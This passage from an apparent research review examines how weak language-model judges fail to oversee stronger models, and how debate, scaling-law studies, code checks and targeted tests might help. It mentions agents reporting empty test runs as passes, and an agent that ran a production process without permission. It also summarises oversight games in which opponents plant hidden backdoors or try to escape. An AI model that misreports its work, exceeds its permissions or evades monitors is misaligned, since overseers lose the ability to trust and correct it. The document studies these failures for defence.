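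Repeated scoring does show how stable a judge is. Lail found that GPT-5.4's scores varied even at temperature zero, which should make a model always choose its most likely token. Averaging eight scores at that setting raised accuracy from 73% to 77%. A judge whose score is close to the threshold may therefore change its verdict on the same log, even at temperature zero.

Votes from different models can cancel mistakes that one model makes every time, provided the models don't share them. If *K* judges make errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, then averaging their scores multiplies the variance of the error by

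(1 + (*K* − 1)·ρ) / *K*

Averaging two independent judges removes half of the variance. Apollo found a correlation of 0.76 between the errors of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so averaging those two would remove only 12%. The best pair in Apollo's test came from different companies, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. It matched the reference ranking slightly better than Opus alone, at 0.91 against 0.90. Apollo also found that two cheap models often beat one expensive model. These gains may be somewhat overstated, because Apollo chose the best combinations on the same data it used to score them.

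Laddha and colleagues had less success with panels. They tried every panel of three from their five best judges, and the best panel beat the best single judge by only 0.06 points because the top judges mostly made the same mistakes. Letting judges discuss their verdicts lowered accuracy.

A majority vote is also the wrong rule when most judges are too lenient. Jain and colleagues found that the majority of their 14 judges caught only 19% of the wrong feedback. When they instead rejected any feedback that at least four judges had rejected, they caught 31% and still accepted 95.5% of the correct feedback. They needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold.

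### Training a small judge

Crupi and colleagues trained small models on 19,484 Java functions, each with a label that said whether it passed its tests. They then tested the models on 5,641 functions written for other tasks, about 70% of them faulty. They measured agreement with the tests by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The figures marked "about" are estimates derived from the kappa scores and the other published figures:

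| Judge | False accepts before and after training | False rejects before and after training | Kappa before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 3 billion | 36%, about 13% | 22%, about 29% | 0.35, 0.57 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 48%, 8% | about 27%, about 50% | 0.20, 0.46 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 78%, 15% | about 7%, about 36% | 0.10, 0.49 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, no special training | 23% | 16% | 0.54 |

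Training made every small judge better overall but also stricter. After training, Llama accepts only 8% of the faulty functions and rejects about half of the correct ones. This is further evidence that a judge's strictness can change a great deal while its size stays the same.

The trained Qwen judge scores slightly higher than GPT-4.1-mini on kappa but slightly lower on balanced accuracy, at about 79% compared with just over 80%. By both measures, a model that runs on a $300 graphics card comes close to a commercial one on this task.

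Training also narrowed the gap between model sizes. Before training, the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 Coder gave the same answer to everything and had a kappa of 0, while the 3-billion-parameter version had a kappa of 0.35. After training, the smaller model reached 0.45 and the larger one 0.57.

Crupi and colleagues claim that small models compete with models 5 to 25 times larger at writing code, not at judging it. They had a small model write ten versions of a function and a trained judge pick one, then compared the result with a single attempt by a larger model from the same family. With Qwen2.5 Coder, the small model alone produced a correct function 36% of the time. Ten attempts and a judge raised this to 52%, against 49% for the larger model. The small model with a judge did significantly better than the larger model in three of five families, about equally well in one, and worse in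 Gemma's. This shows that a small judge is useful for picking from several attempts, but not that it is as accurate as a much larger judge. The larger model might also have improved with ten attempts and a judge.

A trained judge may also have learned new shortcuts. The same five models wrote the functions for training and testing, so the judge could have learned to recognise those models' typical mistakes, and its accuracy could drop on code from another model. Crupi and colleagues read a sample of the faulty functions that the trained Qwen judge had accepted. The most common problem it had missed was an error in the algorithm, in 60% of cases.

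The labels for such training need care too. Crupi and colleagues removed 26 of the 230 tasks in one collection they used because the tests passed even when the function was empty or returned a fixed dummy value. Leaving these tasks in the training data would have taught the judge to accept code that passes the tests without doing the task.

### Cues that sway judges

Several surface cues affect judges' verdicts. *CARE* (2026) cites earlier studies that found judges favoured longer answers and answers from their own model family, and that swapping the order of two answers reversed up to 30% of verdicts. Jiang and colleagues found that order still made a substantial difference when newer models judged code.

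Jayarao and colleagues measured how often the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge kept to its verdict after they changed something that has no bearing on quality:

| Change | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The order of the two responses | 83% | 91% |
| A claim that 90% of people prefer one response | 87% | 92% |
| A named author, such as ChatGPT or a human expert | 91% | 93% |
| The author's demographic group | 88% | 93% |
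| An irrelevant story about the author | 89% | 94% |
| Extra length in the worse response | 74% | 83% |

Length had the strongest effect. Reasoning reduced every cue's effect but didn't eliminate it. These figures measure the stability of a judge's verdicts, not their accuracy, because a judge can stick to a verdict that was wrong from the start. They cover only one size of judge, so they can't show whether a larger one would resist the cues better.

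Laddha and colleagues compared how judges of different sizes responded to the tone of their instructions. When judges were told to be lenient and give credit for partly right answers, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters fell by 10 points. Qwen3 with 14 billion hardly changed, and Qwen3 with 4 billion improved by 2 points, so the smaller Qwen3 judge was more robust than a Llama judge twice its size. An instruction to be strict lowered the accuracy of Phi-4-mini by 12 points when it reasoned first, but by only 1 point when it answered in one word. Qwen3, by contrast, was steadier against the cues in the table when it reasoned.

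Highly capable models have this problem too. Jain and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that leading models can accept some content-free answers more than 80% of the time.

An example from Apollo resembles the empty payments run. An agent asked to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production process without permission, changing live data in ways that are hard to undo. The reference severity was 8 out of 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised the violation but rated it 2, partly because the process had "completed without errors". Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 rated it 5, and GPT-5.5 rated it 7. A small judge might well have missed the violation in such a long record. Sonnet 4.6 found it but still gave more weight to a sign of success.

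## What follows for weak judges that oversee stronger models?

Developers use weak judges mainly because they are cheap and fast, which matters when a judge has to check everything an agent does. For example, every retry after a rejection needs a new verdict in the pipeline that the product engineer zxpmail described in July 2026.

In future there may also be no stronger judge to use. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code, which no person could reliably check for safety. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising a system more capable than its supervisor.

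Such supervision could fail if the judge follows surface cues. A judge that can't take account of "no tests collected" will miss it in every log, so a stronger model that produces many such logs will get them all accepted.

### Mistakes that more votes don't remove

Suppose two judges each get 20% of a set of logs wrong. The first makes its mistakes at random, so it may get different logs wrong each time. The second always wrongly accepts empty runs, which make up 20% of the set, and judges every other log correctly. If a developer has each judge vote seven times on every log and takes the majority, the first judge's error rate falls to about 3%, while the second's stays at 20%.

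This holds whenever the judge accepts a certain kind of bad log more often than not, even if there is no sharp threshold in model size. Asking such a judge the same question again won't help, but changing the question or the evidence may.

### How selection could multiply hollow outputs

A judge's mistakes matter more if its verdicts influence what a model produces next. Here is an illustration with made-up numbers. A developer repeatedly trains a model on those of its outputs that a judge accepts, and each new batch has the same mix of hollow and sound outputs as the accepted part of the last one. The judge accepts a share *h* of the hollow outputs and a share *s* of the sound ones. Each round then changes the odds of a hollow output (the number of hollow outputs divided by the number of sound ones) as follows:

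new odds = old odds × *h* / *s*

If *h* is 0.9 and *s* is 0.6, the odds grow by half in every round. Starting with 5% hollow outputs, this gives:

| Rounds of selection | Hollow outputs | Outputs the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 62% |
| 1 | 7% | 62% |
| 3 | 15% | 65% |
| 5 | 29% | 69% |
| 8 | 57% | 77% |
| 10 | 75% | 83% |

A developer who looked only at the acceptance rate would think the model was improving, even though the share of sound work had fallen from 95% to 25%.

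The result depends on the judge preferring hollow outputs to sound ones. This could happen with test logs, because a real run often prints warnings and skipped tests, while the log of an empty run is short and tidy. But a judge that looks only for "exit 0" accepts both kinds equally if both contain it. Then *h* equals *s*, and the share of hollow outputs stays at 5%. Following a surface cue therefore causes amplification only if the cue is more common in hollow outputs than in sound ones.

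A small preference for hollow outputs does much less damage. With *h* at 0.9 and *s* at 0.85, ten rounds raise the share of hollow outputs to only 8.5%. Even a poor judge that accepted 60% of hollow outputs and 90% of sound ones would reduce the share to less than 0.1% in ten rounds.

Real training is less predictable. The model might find hollow outputs that the judge rates even higher, which would raise *h*, or the developer might notice the problem and stop. A strong model might also infer from the judge's verdicts what the developer wanted, instead of reproducing whatever the judge accepts.

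### Can a strong model learn from a weak one's labels?

Burns and colleagues tested this last possibility with models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, the largest of which had used about ten million times as much computation in training as the smallest. They trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a larger model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling for its performance. Their main measure was

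share of the gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

where each term is an accuracy. A student that merely matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that does as well as if it had learned from correct labels scores 1. A later replication with smaller models, by Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, gives typical values. On average, the supervisors got 79.2% right, the students 82.5% and the ceiling models 86.3%, so the students recovered a little under half of the gap.

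In Burns and colleagues' own experiments, students nearly always beat their supervisors, but by very different amounts:

| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Close to 0 with the weakest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the supervisor was nearly as large as the student |
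| Predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% |

The last task is the closest to a judge's work, and it had the worst results. On the language questions, the students did much better when training rewarded them for being confident in their own answers, even when those answers contradicted the supervisor's labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this method raised the median share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. No method worked well on every task.

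Whether a student copies its supervisor's mistakes depends on how easy those mistakes are to learn. Burns and colleagues showed this with two kinds of faulty labels that had the same accuracy. The first kind came from a supervisor that saw only part of the student's information, so the student could reproduce its mistakes exactly. Students trained on these labels improved very little on their supervisors. For the second kind, the researchers flipped correct labels at random. A student can't predict random mistakes, and students trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels themselves.

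This is a problem when the judge follows surface cues. "Accept any log that contains exit 0" is a simple rule, so a strong student could easily learn it from the judge's verdicts. However, when the supervisors were real small models, larger students copied fewer of their mistakes than smaller students did. Burns and colleagues suspect that this may not last, because future models may be very good at predicting what a human supervisor would say.

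Training for longer can make the student copy more of the supervisor's errors. When the student was much stronger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. On the language questions, stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap, but finding that moment required correct labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also finds, through mathematical analysis, that the weak model's errors limit the student and that the student should not be trained for too long on weak labels.

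Goel and colleagues looked at questions that the weak supervisor got wrong but the strong student model got right when trained on correct labels. When trained on the supervisor's labels instead, the student got 72% of these questions right. It repeated the supervisor's mistake on the other 28%, since each question had only two possible answers. Students also gained less on tasks where they and their supervisors already tended to make the same mistakes. The correlation between shared mistakes and gains was −0.85, though it weakened to −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy between the two models.

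These experiments make it plausible that a strong model trained on a weak judge's verdicts would reject some empty runs that the judge accepts, since the strong model has probably already learned that a run without tests proves nothing. They don't address the selection problem, because the students learned from labels on a fixed set of examples. Burns and colleagues did not study the next stage, in which a model produces its own outputs and is trained to get them accepted.

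### Two models argue and a weak judge decides

Another approach is to give the judge better evidence. In a debate, two strong models argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge picks one. If one model claimed that the payments code had passed its tests, the other could quote "no tests collected" and explain that this means no tests ran.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the question, two possible answers and the arguments. A tool confirmed which quotations came from the story. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model, the consultant, argues for one answer and the judge can question it. The consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

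| What the judge could use | Accuracy of model judges | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 48% | 60% |
| One consultant | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |

More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, because the added persuasiveness helped them more when they argued for the right answer than for the wrong one. The judge became less accurate with more persuasive consultants.

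The judges in this experiment lacked the story but were otherwise about as capable as the debaters. A model judge that could read the story got 92.5% right. The experiment therefore shows that debate helps a judge that can't see the deciding phrase, but it doesn't show whether debate helps one that sees the phrase and doesn't understand its importance.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, came closer to that second case. They used nine sets of questions, including several on mathematics, logic and science where the judge had the same information as the debaters. The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini Pro 1.5. On these questions, debate was better than consultancy, but not clearly better than letting the judge answer alone:

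| Judge | Effect of debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Less accurate |
| GPT-3.5 | More accurate |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, the same model as the debaters | Less accurate |

The evidence for GPT-3.5's gain is only moderately strong, with a *p*-value of 0.037 in a study that made many comparisons. Gemma 7B didn't benefit from debate even on questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Kenton and colleagues think it was probably too weak to learn much from the arguments. If so, a judge needs a minimum level of ability before debate can help it.

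Assigning the consultant an answer at random is pessimistic, because a real model would usually argue for the answer it thinks is right. Kenton and colleagues therefore also looked at cases where the consultant, or one of the debaters, argued for its own choice. On the questions without a hidden text, that choice was correct 84% of the time. Judges followed a consultant about equally often whether it was right or wrong. In a debate, they were much better at noticing a wrong choice, though a little more likely to reject a right one.

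An agent that reports on its own test run is in the position of a consultant. It can mention "exit 0" and leave out how many tests ran, perhaps without meaning to mislead. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in an earlier study, human judges made many of their mistakes because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. A second model that looks for reasons to reject the run would make such evidence harder to obscure.

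The models in both experiments are now old, and stronger judges may benefit more from a debate. The researchers also only prompted the models to debate, so neither experiment shows what would happen if developers trained debaters over many rounds to win a weak judge's approval.

### Questions that a machine can answer

A weak model may also be able to ask a useful question even if it can't judge the answer. In *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, 2025), language models wrote short programs and asked one another what the programs would print. A computer ran each program to find the correct answer. The model that set the question also had to supply nine wrong answers, and each multiple-choice test used three of them. A separate check rejected questions too similar to the same model's earlier ones.

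Four weaker models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Haiku 3 and Claude Haiku 3.5, first played against one another. Two stronger models, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, then answered the weaker models' questions. These questions distinguished the two stronger models from each other, and the ranking of the models hardly changed when the stronger two also wrote questions. The rankings also agreed moderately to strongly with those from other benchmarks.

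Haiku 3.5 failed to write a single question that it could answer reliably, but it could still take part in testing stronger models because the computer supplied the answers. The result shows that a weak model can help to test a stronger one when something else determines which answers are correct. It doesn't show that a weak judge can recognise good work.

A weak judge of the payments code could work in a similar way. It might not notice a pointless test such as `assert amount == amount`, but it could suggest refunding an order twice, or refunding an order that doesn't exist, and have a computer run the code. Someone would still have to know what the code should do. SKATE avoids this because the correct answer is by definition whatever the program prints.

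The method also can't find a weakness that none of the models asks about, and Gould and colleagues acknowledge that all the models might share a blind spot. A model that can run code would answer these questions easily, so testing current agents this way would need different tasks.

### How success depends on the capability gap

These results suggest that the task matters as well as how much weaker the judge is. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure both. They describe oversight as a game between a guard and an opponent that tries to get past it, and rate the players with Elo, a system from chess. If the guard's rating is *G* and the opponent's is *O*, the guard's chance of winning is

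1 / (1 + 10^((*O* − *G*) / 400))

Equal ratings give a 50% chance. A guard that is 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time.

Each model has a general rating, based on how often people prefer its answers, and a separate rating for each role in each game. Engels and colleagues expect the rating in a game to depend on general ability in three stages. Below a floor, a model can't play the game at all, so being slightly more capable makes no difference. Above the floor, the rating rises steadily until it reaches a ceiling, where the model plays as well as the game allows. More ability then doesn't raise the rating any further. In noughts and crosses, for example, two perfect players always draw.

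To test this idea, they had models write programs for a simple counting game. Two players take turns adding between one and four to a total, and the player who reaches 21 wins. The programs' ratings showed a floor, a rise and then a ceiling that began once the models had found the winning strategy, with some scatter among the weaker models.

For a judge of test logs, the floor would be the range of ability in which it can't tell an empty run from a real one. Replacing it with a slightly better model from the same range wouldn't help. The ceiling would come when a judge catches every empty run that a log can reveal, after which only more evidence, such as the tests themselves, would help. In these curves, the rating climbs gradually from the floor rather than jumping. Engels and colleagues chose the shape of the curve in advance, and used simpler shapes for games where the data didn't support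 bends at both the floor and the ceiling.

They then studied four games that resemble oversight more closely:

| Game | What the guard has to do | Effect of greater general ability | Guard's success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one secret enemy in a group of six | Both roles improve, guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right answer after hearing both sides | Guards improve, debaters stay about the same | 51.7% |
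| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw that the opponent has planted in a program | Both roles improve, opponents faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | Guards improve, opponents stay about the same | 9.4% |

At a gap of 400 points, guards did poorly in every game. The figure for debate looks much better than the others, but a judge would be right half the time by guessing, while a player that acts at random in the other three games almost never wins.

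The values in the third column determine what happens as the gap grows. Suppose a guard is 200 points ahead in the game against an opponent with the same general ability. If opponents gain one point in the game for each point of general ability, an opponent 400 points more capable than the guard will be 200 points ahead in the game, and the guard will win 24% of the time. If greater ability doesn't help opponents at all, the guard will still win 76% of the time. A developer should therefore look for checks that are no easier for a more capable model to evade.

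In Backdoor Code, the more capable opponents did better because more of their hidden flaws worked. The working flaws were no harder for a guard to spot. A stronger model can therefore cause more oversight failures by producing more flaws that work, even if it is no better at deceiving the judge.

The success rates in the table already account for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next, and so on. The chain works only if every check succeeds. In the example with a 200-point advantage and opponents that improve with ability, a single check across the whole gap succeeds 24% of the time, while two checks across 200 points each have a 25% chance of both succeeding. The chain helps more when the guard has a larger advantage. At 400 points, using two checks instead of one raises the chance of success from 50% to 58%.

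These figures are not forecasts, because the researchers told the models to act deceptively, the general ratings partly reflect which answers people like, and the calculation treats the steps of a chain as independent. In Backdoor Code, the guard also faces a model that is trying to deceive it, whereas an empty test run may be an honest mistake.

### When judges make the same mistakes

The obvious remedy for a weak judge is to add a second one, preferably a stronger one. How much this helps depends on how often both judges are wrong about the same output. Goel and colleagues started from an existing measure of this:

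*k* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here is the share of items that both judges get right or both get wrong. Expected agreement is the share their accuracies would produce if their mistakes were unrelated. On this measure, 0 means their mistakes overlap no more than chance predicts, and 1 means they always coincide. Goel and colleagues extended the measure to account for which wrong answer each model gives and how confident it is.

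Suppose two judges each accept 10% of bad outputs, and a developer releases only what both accept:

| Overlap *k* on bad outputs | Bad outputs that both judges accept |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

With an overlap of 0.5, the second judge removes less than half of the bad outputs that the first one misses. It would remove nine tenths of them if the two judges' mistakes were unrelated.

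Goel and colleagues compared the mistakes of 130 models on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More accurate models had more overlap in their mistakes, even after adjusting for accuracy, and the trend was stronger for instruction-tuned models. Pairing two strong judges may therefore help less than pairing two weak ones, at least in relative terms.

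A strong judge won't necessarily share a weak judge's mistakes. The comparison covered models of similar accuracy, and a stronger judge's greater ability may be what lets it notice "no tests collected". The overlap matters more for mistakes that the stronger judge also makes, such as trusting a misleading running time. The wrong feedback on students' programs that all 14 judges missed may be another example.

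A judge can also make the same mistakes as the model it checks. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark other models' answers without access to the correct ones. Qwen2.5 72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5 7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the smaller Qwen model had scored lower on a multiple-choice version of the test (41% against 51%). All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for the models' accuracy. The effect tended to be larger for smaller judges.

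The evidence is correlational, and the models tested date from early 2025 or before. But the evidence gives developers a reason to avoid using a judge from the same family as the model it checks. If both treat "exit 0" as proof of success, the model will mistakenly report an empty run as a pass, and the judge will accept the report.

### Does following surface cues lead to failed oversight?

A weak judge fails in this way only if it cannot understand the deciding phrase and nothing else in the process makes up for that. Often something else does. A short program can count the tests in a run, so an empty test run is a poor example of a threat to oversight.

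Breaking a task into parts can also make it easy enough for a weak judge. A judge that wrongly answers "did the code pass its tests?" might correctly answer "how many tests ran?" and "does a run with no tests show that the code works?" Some methods of scalable oversight combine the answers to easy questions into an answer to a hard one. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes related evidence from mathematics. A model trained with feedback on each step of its reasoning solved 78% of a set of competition problems, substantially more than one trained with feedback only on final answers. However, mathematical reasoning divides neatly into steps, and the paper describes it as an open question whether the approach will work as well in medicine or law.

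Developers can also train the stronger model to make its work easier to check. Recchia and colleagues describe an experiment with school maths problems in which one model learned to write correct solutions and another to write convincing wrong ones, while a smaller model learned to tell them apart. The solutions became easier for people to check, with a modest loss of accuracy. In another experiment, people who saw a model's criticisms of a summary found about 50% more flaws than people working alone.

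Debate works less well when the right answer is hard to defend. An experienced engineer, or a capable model, may flag a test run as suspicious without being able to explain why. Recchia and colleagues point out that a debater in this position might do better defending an answer that is easier to argue for. A dishonest debater can also make an argument so long that its opponent can't find the flaw. Both problems may get worse on harder questions, where a weak judge most needs help.

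Most experiments on debate check only whether the judge reaches the right verdict. Recchia and colleagues object that a judge may reject a faulty solution without having found the fault. For example, a judge that rejects the empty payments run because its log is short will accept a longer log of a run that tested nothing. To detect such cases, they assembled five collections of solutions in which experts had marked the errors. The collections cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban.

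The argument from surface cues is strongest for work whose faults don't show up in a log or a simple check. Every test in a suite can run and pass even though none covers the most important requirement, for example that a customer can't receive the same refund twice. To notice the omission, a judge has to know what should have been tested. A debate helps only if one of the debaters notices it, and a machine can run the missing test only after someone has written it. If the judge also prefers neat reports to ones that admit gaps, selecting models by its verdicts will favour those that don't mention their gaps.

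## How can a judge be tested and its blind spots covered?

Before relying on a judge, a developer can test whether it follows surface cues. The test described here needs about a hundred test logs and distinguishes a judge that reads the deciding phrase from one that is only strict or lenient. No test covers every cue, so the developer also needs safeguards against the hollow passes the judge will still accept.

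### Four versions of one log

Each item starts with the log of a sound run, such as this made-up one:

```
Running test suite: payments
42 tests run, 0 failures
Finished in 3.1 s
Status OK, exit 0
```

The developer then changes two lines independently. The line with the count determines whether the run is sound or hollow, and the last line contains either success words or something neutral:

| Version | Line with the count | Last line | Did the code pass its tests? |
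|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, with success words | 42 tests run, 0 failures | Status OK, exit 0 | yes |
| Hollow, with success words | 0 tests run, 0 failures | Status OK, exit 0 | no |
| Sound, without success words | 42 tests run, 0 failures | Log saved to run.txt | yes |
| Hollow, without success words | 0 tests run, 0 failures | Log saved to run.txt | no |

All four versions contain "0 failures", so a judge can't do well by treating every zero as a bad sign. The pattern of verdicts shows what kind of judge it is:

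| Judge | Sound, with | Hollow, with | Sound, without | Hollow, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the count | accept | reject | accept | reject |
| Relies on success words | accept | accept | reject | reject |
| Accepts everything | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| Rejects everything | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| Uses both, but success words outweigh the count | accept | accept | accept | reject |

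A judge that lets success words outweigh the count gets three of the four versions right. But if most hollow runs in practice end in "exit 0", the judge will accept most of them.

To build more items, the developer can run real test suites with several test runners, then run each suite again with a filter that matches no tests. The right answer is then known without anyone having to judge it. The items should vary in wording ("no tests collected", "0 tests run", "nothing matched the filter") and in where the deciding phrase appears, such as just before the end or above several hundred lines of setup messages.

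A person should check the finished logs, even though a language model would be faster. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) points out that if the checking model and the tested models prefer the same sentences, the check will select items that are easier for the tested models.

### Running the test on a size ladder

The Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters would be suitable for comparing judges of different sizes. Each model should get the same prompt, once with reasoning off and once with it on, because reasoning helped some judges and not others.

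The developer should record probabilities as well as verdicts. Here are made-up log-odds of "pass" for a small judge, where a positive number means that it accepts the log:

| | Sound | Hollow |
|---|---|---|
| With success words | 4 | 0.5 |
| Without success words | 2 | −1.5 |

Changing the count from 42 to 0 lowers the log-odds by 3.5, and adding success words raises them by 2. The judge therefore narrowly but wrongly accepts the hollow log with success words. Suppose that in a larger judge the count lowers the log-odds by 5, while success words still raise them by 2. Its log-odds for the hollow logs are −1 with success words and −3 without, so all four verdicts are right. Success words influence the larger judge as much as the smaller one, although the verdicts alone would suggest that it had stopped following the cue.

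Surface features can also affect a token's probability independently of its meaning, as *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) notes, so the answer words and their formatting should stay the same throughout. When a judge reasons first, the probability of its final word depends on the reasoning it has just written. Instead of using that probability, the developer can run the judge ten times, with some randomness, and use the share of "pass" verdicts.

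A model can give different verdicts on identical requests. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) had a 9-billion-parameter model check 293 factual claims twice, with settings that should have made its answers repeatable. Its verdict changed on 20 claims, and 11 of those changes made a right verdict wrong or a wrong one right. Running the whole test twice shows how large a difference between two judges could be due to chance.

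### How many items are enough?

McNemar's exact test compares two judges on the same items, using only the items that exactly one of them gets right. If the judges are equally good, each of these items is as likely to favour one as the other. Suppose a large judge is right on 18 logs that a small one gets wrong, and the small one is right on 4 that the large one gets wrong. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time.

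Small sets can reveal only large differences. Pavlíček and colleagues calculate that ten such items reach significance at the usual 5% level only if they split at least 9 to 1. Twenty items must split at least 15 to 5, and thirty at least 21 to 9. The test also assumes that items are independent, so several rewordings of one log shouldn't count as separate items, because they tend to fail together. The test is worth running separately on the hollow logs with success words, since an overall score can hide a weakness there.

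A judge may also make no mistakes at all. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect score:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A judge that rejects all of 100 hollow logs could still accept up to 3% of them in the long run, and one that rejects all of 300 could accept up to 1%. The bound applies only to the kinds of hollow logs that the developer included in the test.

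### When should a developer reject an output?

The answer depends on what each mistake costs. Let *h* be the probability that an output is hollow, *A* the cost of a false accept and *R* the cost of a false reject. Accepting the output has an expected cost of *h*·*A*, and rejecting it has an expected cost of (1 − *h*)·*R*. Rejecting is cheaper when

*h*·*A* > (1 − *h*)·*R*, which means *h* > *R* / (*R* + *A*)

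For payments software, a false accept might be nine times as bad as a false reject. With *A* = 9*R*, the developer should reject any output that is more than 10% likely to be hollow. If a false reject is three times as bad as a false accept, as zxpmail considered for agents that retry after every rejection, then *A* = *R*/3 and the developer should reject only outputs that are more than 75% likely to be hollow.

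The probability that a rejected output is hollow has to be calculated for the mix of outputs that the judge receives in use. Half the logs in the four-version test are hollow, but the share in use may be much lower. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are hollow, and a judge rejects 90% of the hollow ones and 10% of the sound ones. It rejects 45 hollow outputs and 95 sound ones, so only 32% of the rejected outputs are hollow.

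The developer should still follow the judge if the threshold is 10%, but would do better to accept everything if it is 75%, even though the judge is fairly accurate. If a false accept does 1 point of harm and a false reject does 3, accepting all 1,000 outputs does 50 points of harm, while following the judge does 5 + 285 = 290.

If the judge reports probabilities, the developer can apply the threshold to them directly, but should first check them against labelled outputs. About one in ten of the outputs that the judge rates 10% likely to be hollow should turn out to be hollow.

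### Let code check what it can count

The easiest safeguard is a program that finds the number of tests before the log goes to any model. Such checks tend to be reliable but narrow. *ProofPatch* (2026) studied whether mathematical statements written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, matched the informal statements they came from. When machine-checked evidence could overrule a language model's verdict, it changed only seven of 1,487 verdicts, five of them for the better.

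The program that reads the log can also be wrong. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) examined SWE-bench, a benchmark that tests whether coding agents can fix real software problems. Its programs extracted test results by matching patterns in the logs, and one of them misread test names that ran over two lines. With a better program, Yu and colleagues found wrong fixes that had been counted as passes, 64 in one version of the benchmark and 79 in another. SWE-bench has also made the opposite mistake. *Beyond Final Code* (2025) reports that all eight agents passed every test on one task, but the benchmark marked them as failed.

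A program should therefore have a third result, besides "tests ran" and "no tests ran", for logs whose format it doesn't recognise. Those logs should go to a judge or a person instead of counting as passes.

Giving the extracted facts to the judge is also risky. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) asked judges whether cited documents were still in force and gave them a record of which ones had been replaced. With a correct record, the judges did almost as well as a simple lookup. When the researchers removed some entries, the judges caught markedly fewer replaced documents than they had from the texts alone. For three of the four judges, a warning that the record was incomplete or unverified reversed most of this drop but also brought back false alarms. A judge that receives a wrong test count might likewise trust it over the log.

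Counting also can't show whether the tests are any good. Yu and colleagues wrote more tests for SWE-bench tasks whose original tests were too weak. Of the fixes for these tasks that had passed the original tests, 28% were wrong in one version of the benchmark and 16% in the other.

### Require a quotation and check that it exists

For logs that code can't interpret, the developer can require the judge to quote the line that supports its verdict, then have a program look for that line in the log. If the judge invents a line, its verdict doesn't count.

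Comparing a judge's quotations with the answer needs some tolerance, because requiring an exact match can discard many genuine quotations. In *TenetBench* (2026), a judge had to quote the passage in an answer that broke a professional code of ethics. Only 62% of its 1,343 quotations matched the answer exactly. Most of the others had lost formatting symbols or were shortened or reordered, and 85, about 6%, didn't occur in the answer at all.

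An accurate quotation may not support the judge's verdict. For example, a judge could quote "exit 0" from a run in which no tests ran, so the developer should ask for the line that shows how many tests ran. A judge may also quote the right line and then rule against it. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) had judges list the evidence for and against a claim before ruling on it, and allowed them to give an undecided verdict. In most cases where there was evidence on both sides but a judge ruled one way, the judge had itself listed the evidence it ruled against. A judge might likewise quote "no tests collected" and still accept the run.

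A second model can check what each quotation establishes, but this has had limited success. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 300 claims with prepared evidence. Some models proposed quotations, code confirmed that the quotations were genuine, and another model assessed them without knowing what they were supposed to prove. Code then derived the verdict. The procedure reached no verdict on almost half of the claims, and 77% to 81% of the verdicts it did reach were right, depending on the models. A single model with 9 billion parameters was right on 75% of the claims it decided and used less than a quarter of the tokens.

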